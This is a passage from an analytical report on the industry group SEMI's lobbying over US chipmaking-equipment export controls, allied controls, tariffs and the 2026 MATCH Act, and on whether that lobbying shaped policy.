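The paper is clearer about the Wassenaar Arrangement than SEMI's American statements are. SEMI Europe wrote that the arrangement, a consensus-based regime that includes Russia, could no longer set multilateral export control rules, and it called for "an alternative forum". So when SEMI asks for "multilateral" controls, it probably does not mean that Russia must agree, and would accept agreement among a smaller group of producing countries, as in the plurilateral regime it had proposed in 2021.

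The paper is harder to reconcile with the January 2023 comment, in which SEMI told Washington that allied restrictions on specific tools would achieve little without broader controls on factories. In Brussels, SEMI asked allied governments to keep any new controls very targeted. It could reply that a control on a few advanced factories is targeted because it singles out particular users, and it had preferred controls of that kind in 2020. Even so, European officials would not have learned from the paper that SEMI had asked for wider restrictions on ASML's Chinese customers.

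### Tariffs take over in 2025

Tariffs dominated SEMI's public work in the United States after the Trump administration raised them in April 2025. That month the Commerce Department also opened an investigation, which could lead to further tariffs, into whether imports of chips and chipmaking equipment threatened national security. SEMI's chief executive, Ajit Manocha, and the head of its Americas branch held meetings in Washington with officials and on Capitol Hill. Members' executives also visited Congress, where tariffs were the "highest priority for congressional staff", according to SEMI's *Public Policy*. SEMI filed comments in the investigation. It also worked on the tax credit for chip factories, fees for skilled-worker visas, patent fees, and possible tariffs on robots and industrial machinery.

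SEMI can lobby much more easily on tariffs and tax credits than on export controls, because its American and foreign members mostly agree on them. In 2025 ASML, ASM, Lam Research and the US arm of Tokyo Electron signed a SEMI letter asking Congress to extend the tax credit and widen it to cover the whole supply chain. The same four companies would be very unlikely to sign a letter about which machines Japan and the Netherlands should stop selling to China.

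Export controls were mostly a side issue in this work. In December 2025 SEMI commented on a government programme to promote exports of American AI technology. It recommended faster licensing, "risk-based licensing" to prevent misuse or diversion, and allowing vetted foreign companies to take part. These comments were about how to run the programme and barely addressed the dispute over US-only equipment controls.

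SEMI's tone towards the government also became warmer. When the White House issued proclamations on chip and mineral tariffs, SEMI said it "supports the Administration's commitment" to strengthening US supply chains. In its 2026 US policy strategy, SEMI asks for trade policy that protects American companies' market access "while advancing national security objectives".

SEMI kept its request on export controls but shortened it. More than 80 representatives of member companies went to Washington from March 3 to 5, 2026, and met over 100 congressional offices and committees. Among other things, they asked for "narrowly tailored, coordinated export controls", according to SEMI's *Washington DC*. SEMI still makes its fuller case against unilateral controls, including the point about foreign availability, on its standing policy page. "Coordinated" is easier for every member to accept than "multilateral",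 since governments can coordinate without all adopting the same restriction.

### Spending and lobbyists

The table below lacks quarterly LD-2 totals for SEMI's own lobbying from 2022 to 2025, so it uses the tax-return totals for 2022 and 2024 instead. SEMI is the client in every row and is also the registrant in both 2026 reports, so none of the figures are SIA's.

| Period | Record | Spending | Export-control subjects | Offices contacted |
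|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Dec 2021 | Franklin Square Group's reports | $180,000 | Export controls in general | Congress, White House, Commerce, BIS, National Security Council |
| Jan–Sep 2022 | Franklin Square Group's reports | $150,000 | Export controls in general | The same |
| 2022 | SEMI's tax return | $856,421 | Not itemised | Not itemised |
| 2024 | SEMI's tax return | $1,808,946 | Not itemised | Not itemised |
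| Jan–Mar 2026 | SEMI's LD-2 | $450,000 | Export licences, emerging and foundational technologies, Chip Security Act and other bills | Congress, BIS, Commerce, State, National Security Council, US Trade Representative and others |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | SEMI's LD-2 | $470,000 | The same, plus the MATCH Act and five more bills on export controls or BIS | The same, plus Treasury |

SEMI's tax returns cover political spending as well as lobbying, so they are not strictly comparable with its LD-2 reports. The spending in the returns averages about $214,000 a quarter in 2022 and $452,000 in 2024. SEMI's spending in early 2026 was therefore close to its 2024 level, and most of the growth came before SEMI first listed the MATCH Act in its reports. Its total spending rose by only $20,000 in the quarter when it did so.

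Franklin Square Group, an outside lobbying firm, worked for SEMI from February 2021 to October 31, 2022, although it did not file the termination until January 20, 2023. According to ProPublica, it described its work in almost the same words each quarter, covering "export controls and incentives for domestic semiconductor manufacturing". The work ended just over three weeks after BIS announced the equipment rule, but the new rule is an unlikely reason to stop paying for help with export controls. SEMI may have needed the firm less because Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act that summer, providing subsidies, the firm's other main subject.

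SEMI's own staff had also been lobbying BIS. One of them, Kimberly Ekmark, had worked at the Commerce Department from 2017 to 2019 and then for the US Trade Representative, according to ProPublica. The bills on SEMI's record from 2021 and 2022 mostly concerned subsidies and tax credits. Lobbying on the October 2022 export controls would not appear among them, because an agency issued that rule and there was no bill number to report.

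By 2026 Congress was writing export control bills, and SEMI lobbied on them. In its report for the second quarter, SEMI (2026) listed bills on BIS's licensing, computer systems and enforcement, and on how well chip controls work. Its five lobbyists on trade included Marc Coldiron, a former supervisory specialist at BIS, and Mary Bischoping, a former lawyer for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and former deputy assistant secretary at the State Department. Bischoping was not in the first-quarter report, which named four lobbyists on trade (SEMI, 2026). The House sent the MATCH Act to the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to the text of U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*. Bischoping's experience was obviously useful for that bill, but the second-quarter report also lists Bischoping under taxes, energy and labour.

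### Silence on the MATCH Act

SEMI appears to have taken no public position on the MATCH Act. Its second-quarter report lists the bill in its "entirety", which means only that SEMI did not limit its lobbying to particular provisions. The first-quarter report does not list the bill, possibly because of when its sponsors introduced it.

SEMI's published principles do not settle the question either, because a supporter of the bill could quote SEMI's call for multilateral controls and an opponent could quote Cooney's line about opposing "unilateral actions". The bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable controls, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their equipment. The bill's aim is close to what SEMI wanted in January 2023, when it argued that allied controls had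 to be as broad as American ones, but SEMI's foreign members have good reason to oppose the bill's method. A Dutch lawmaker called the bill "disastrous for ASML", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

SEMI's mixed membership best explains this silence, but it explains the earlier record less well. If SEMI had always been afraid to offend its members, it would hardly have told BIS that Dutch and Japanese controls were likely to be too weak. In early 2023 its American members were losing sales under a rule already in force, and those losses seem to have outweighed other members' objections. The criticism that Cooney answered may then have made SEMI more careful.

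SEMI may have been quieter in the following years for simpler reasons. The Netherlands and Japan adopted some controls in 2023, which met part of its request, and tariffs gave it a more urgent problem from 2025. Neither explains its public silence in 2026, when Congress was considering a bill about the gap SEMI had complained of and SEMI was paying people to lobby on it. SEMI may also have judged, as lobbyists often do, that it would get further in private. Because Applied Materials and ASML both sit on its board, private lobbying has the added advantage that neither company would read about what SEMI said.

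## Did the lobbying change US policy?

US policy moved partly in the direction SEMI wanted, mostly through pressure on allies to tighten their controls and very little through looser American rules. BIS refused to wait for allied agreement before imposing controls, though it fixed some details that commenters had complained about. Congress later took up the complaint that allies' rules were looser, and by December 2026 it was close to passing a bill that would force allies to match the American restrictions. The public record does not show that SEMI caused any of this. Its members and other lobby groups pressed for similar changes, and the government had its own reasons to want them.

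### What the allies agreed to in 2023

Japan's equipment controls took effect in July 2023 and the new Dutch ones in September. Both governments required licences for lists of advanced machines, an approach SEMI had called "largely ineffective" in January 2023. BIS had restricted everything bound for advanced Chinese factories and stopped American engineers from working there, but Japan and the Netherlands did neither.

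Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore keep selling these factories unlisted machines, spare parts and servicing, even if the United States had put the owner on its Entity List. The United States had obtained matching controls on particular tools, but not the broader controls that SEMI thought necessary.

### How BIS answered the comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule. It answered those about chipmaking equipment under 63 headings in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the revised equipment rule it released in October 2023. Many commenters made SEMI's main argument about foreign substitutes. They also pointed out that Congress had said in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that it preferred multilateral controls.

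BIS replied that the security concerns were too urgent for it to wait, and that it was acting "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption". Such adoption was unlikely because Russia can veto additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. BIS was more flexible about details.

| What commenters asked for | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| Secure multilateral support before imposing controls | Refused |
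| Drop a control on machines that deposit thin cobalt layers | Agreed |
| Extend another control to "electroless" plating, a different way of depositing cobalt | Agreed, which made the control stricter |
| Narrow the restrictions on supplies for companies making chip tools in China | Agreed in part, limiting them to items on the Commerce Control List |
| Exempt the production of tools for older chips | Refused |
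| Let US and allied companies keep using suppliers in China | Agreed, through a temporary general licence with conditions |
| Exclude masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern | Agreed |
| Publish a list of the advanced factories | Promised more Entity List additions, but not a complete list |

A commenter explained that BIS's wording of the cobalt control also covered machines that factories had used for more than a decade to make much older chips, such as 65-nanometre ones. BIS agreed that the wording did not match what it had meant to control. Another commenter made nearly the same case against a different deposition control, but BIS did not adopt the suggested wording.

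The concessions helped some SEMI members more than others. Companies based in the United States and many allied countries could use the temporary licence, but not if they had Chinese majority owners. BIS refused to exempt tools for older chips because it wanted to stop China from building up its own equipment industry, which includes SEMI member NAURA.

One commenter complained, as SEMI had, that no ally had restricted its own citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China. BIS could not change allied law, so it eased its own rule for US persons working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries. The change helped ASML and Tokyo Electron at least as much as their American competitors, whose machines still needed licences under other parts of the rule.

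BIS also said its new licensing policy would consider how easily a buyer could replace the American item. This is the closest it came to SEMI's fallback request for more licences. But the Semiconductor Industry Association had asked for much the same, and BIS attributed the comments only to "a commenter" or "many commenters".

Overall, the 2023 rule was stricter than the one it revised. It covered more types of equipment and applied to Macau and other places under US arms embargoes as well as to mainland China. For one class of lithography machine, BIS cut the permitted share of US content to zero, so a Dutch machine with any controlled American content could need a US licence. BIS waived this limit if the exporting country had its own export controls on the machine. In September 2024, the Dutch government took over licensing of the two ASML models concerned.

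BIS also only partly met SEMI's request for a chance to comment before rules take effect. It delayed most of the changes by 30 days, until November 17, but accepted comments until December 18.

### The argument reaches Congress

In August 2024 two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, wrote to the head of BIS about controls "taken unilaterally". Their letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), listed four differences between American controls and those of Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands:

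- The allies had no similar list of restricted companies and no similar restrictions on end use.
- They licensed sales much more leniently.
- Their lists of controlled tools still differed somewhat from the American one.
- Only the United States restricted memory chips and the equipment for making them.

Lofgren and Padilla followed SEMI's reasoning about lost sales and research money closely, and warned that some companies risked a "death spiral".

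Their best example was Lam Research, once the only supplier of certain machines for etching memory chips. After Lam had to stop supporting its machines at the Chinese memory chipmaker YMTC in late 2022, Tokyo Electron quickly developed a replacement, according to the letter. They also cited ASML's growth in China, which is weaker evidence because ASML has no American rival in lithography.

The letter does not mention SEMI. Lofgren and Padilla cited New York Fed and CSIS research on the cost of controls, took one example from KLA, and referred to US companies they had spoken to. They said these companies were not asking to return to the Chinese market, whereas SEMI's fallback had been to ask for more licences to sell there. They were also willing to support tariffs on allied technology that competed with American products, which SEMI could hardly endorse because it has foreign members. The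 toolmakers are therefore a more likely source for the letter than SEMI, though SEMI may have helped make the argument familiar.

Lofgren and Padilla asked BIS to use every form of leverage on the allies and to pause further unilateral controls until it had shown they would not damage US competitiveness. BIS issued its next major equipment rule less than four months later.

### Rewards and exemptions for allies

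BIS first tried a more cooperative approach. In September 2024 it issued worldwide licence requirements for some advanced technologies, including quantum computers and certain chipmaking equipment, along with a licence exception for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Governments could qualify without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement. This approach resembles the "plurilateral" regime SEMI had proposed in 2021. The exception eased trade between allies but did not restore American sales to China.

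The December 2024 rule applied more directly to foreign toolmakers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to certain foreign-made chipmaking tools. It also covered tools containing essential components, such as chips, that nobody could have made without US technology. Almost any modern machine contains chips, so the rule could cover a machine with no American parts.

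BIS then exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan or Malaysia. This left open the gap in controls that mattered most to American toolmakers, because the new rule could cover a machine that Lam built in Malaysia, while Tokyo Electron could ship a competing machine from Japan under Japanese rules alone.

BIS did act on one request from industry, which was to identify the factories and companies of concern. It added more of them to the Entity List when it issued the new rule. This made the rules clearer but also restricted more customers. The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, with comments due on January 31, 2025, while BIS was still working through the comments on its 2023 rules.

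### The affiliates rule and its suspension

In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. Until then, a subsidiary that BIS had not named could usually keep buying American goods, even if its parent could not. US allies had no equivalent rule, so the change was likely to widen the difference between US and allied controls that SEMI had complained about.

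BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce between the United States and China. The suspension benefited American toolmakers, but bargaining with Beijing explains its timing much better than lobbying does. The rule was to return on November 10, 2026 unless BIS acted again, and it is unclear whether BIS did.

### The MATCH Act turns the complaint on allies

The MATCH Act would address the gap between American and allied rules by making the allied ones stricter. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in April 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The bill lists ensuring a "level global playing field" among its aims. SEMI used a similar phrase in its 2021 letter, but the wording is too common to show that the sponsors took it from SEMI.

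As introduced, the bill would work to a timetable that starts when it becomes law:

1. US officials immediately begin asking allies to adopt matching controls.
2. By day 60, they list the equipment and the Chinese facilities that the controls should cover.
3. By day 90, they tell Congress which allies have not acted.
4. By day 150, they either certify that every allied supplier country has matching controls or name those that do not.
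5. For any country they name, they issue rules extending US controls to its exports.

They could delay the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching the controls.

To pass the test, an ally would have to block sales of the listed equipment to all of China, except to existing factories that foreign companies own and run. It would also have to refuse licences for any covered item going to an advanced Chinese factory, and for servicing such items there. Japan would then have to stop Screen from selling even an ordinary cleaning machine to such a factory. If Japan did not, the United States would try to block the sale, and would have jurisdiction if the machine contained any controlled American content.

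The second requirement is very close to the allied controls SEMI had requested in January 2023. But the bill would also treat facilities owned by Chinese toolmakers as restricted, and it lists NAURA among the companies that warrant "comprehensive export controls". The bill would hurt SEMI's Dutch, Japanese and Chinese members.

According to the Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, the Commerce Department would act "unilaterally" if allies failed the test. The United States would make that decision alone, but the resulting controls would block foreign companies' sales as well as American ones. SEMI's economic argument was about controls that block only American companies' sales.

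The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The substitute text published for that meeting (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gave officials some room to exclude listed equipment or companies if they explained their reasoning and certified that the government had no information to the contrary.

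Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Senate leaders planned to include it with two bills on AI chips, despite "significant opposition in the tech industry" to all three, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website. In August, Semafor reported that the White House also opposed the three bills.

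The bills gained support in November for reasons largely unrelated to toolmakers. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limiting chip exports after a spy scandal involving the AI chip company Nvidia.

The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). A Dutch minister said the bill went too far and would hurt European industry, as Stan reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*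 (2026). ASML expected to earn about a fifth of its 2026 revenue in China, and the bill threatened both its sales and its servicing income there.

On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills to the defence package. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), this was the last approval the sponsors needed. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that the text could appear within days. Negotiators had kept the 150-day period but softened the ban on servicing, so companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China. The MATCH Act was not yet law as of December 4, 2026.

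### How much of this was SEMI's doing?

The US government wanted allied export controls before SEMI filed its comment in January 2023. News of the agreement with the Netherlands and Japan came out days before the filing, so the comment cannot have caused the agreement. SEMI had asked for a plurilateral regime two years before the filing, but officials who wanted to keep advanced tools out of China had their own reasons to approach the countries that made them.

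SEMI was one of many groups lobbying on the controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association made similar requests, and toolmakers had a separate group, the Coalition of Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers. Individual companies also lobbied for themselves. Applied Materials reported spending $1.91 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than twice the lobbying figure in SEMI's tax return, and $3.34 million in 2025. These totals include lobbying on other subjects, but they show that SEMI's largest American members did not depend on it to lobby the federal government.

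Better evidence of SEMI's influence would be a change that BIS made after SEMI alone had requested it. The cobalt control is worth checking because the request was so specific that the public comments should show who made it. BIS might have spotted the same mistake unaided, so internal emails, successive drafts of a rule or an official's account of the decision would be even stronger evidence. No evidence of this kind has emerged for SEMI. BIS's replies do not name the commenters, and neither the Lofgren–Padilla letter nor the MATCH Act as introduced mentions SEMI.

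SEMI probably had the most influence on technical details, where BIS needed the industry's knowledge and could give way without weakening its policy. It may also have helped prevent stricter rules that BIS considered but never published, though that influence would be very hard to detect from outside. The exemption for Japan and the Netherlands in December 2024 suited SEMI's foreign members, but those two governments had far more bargaining power than SEMI.
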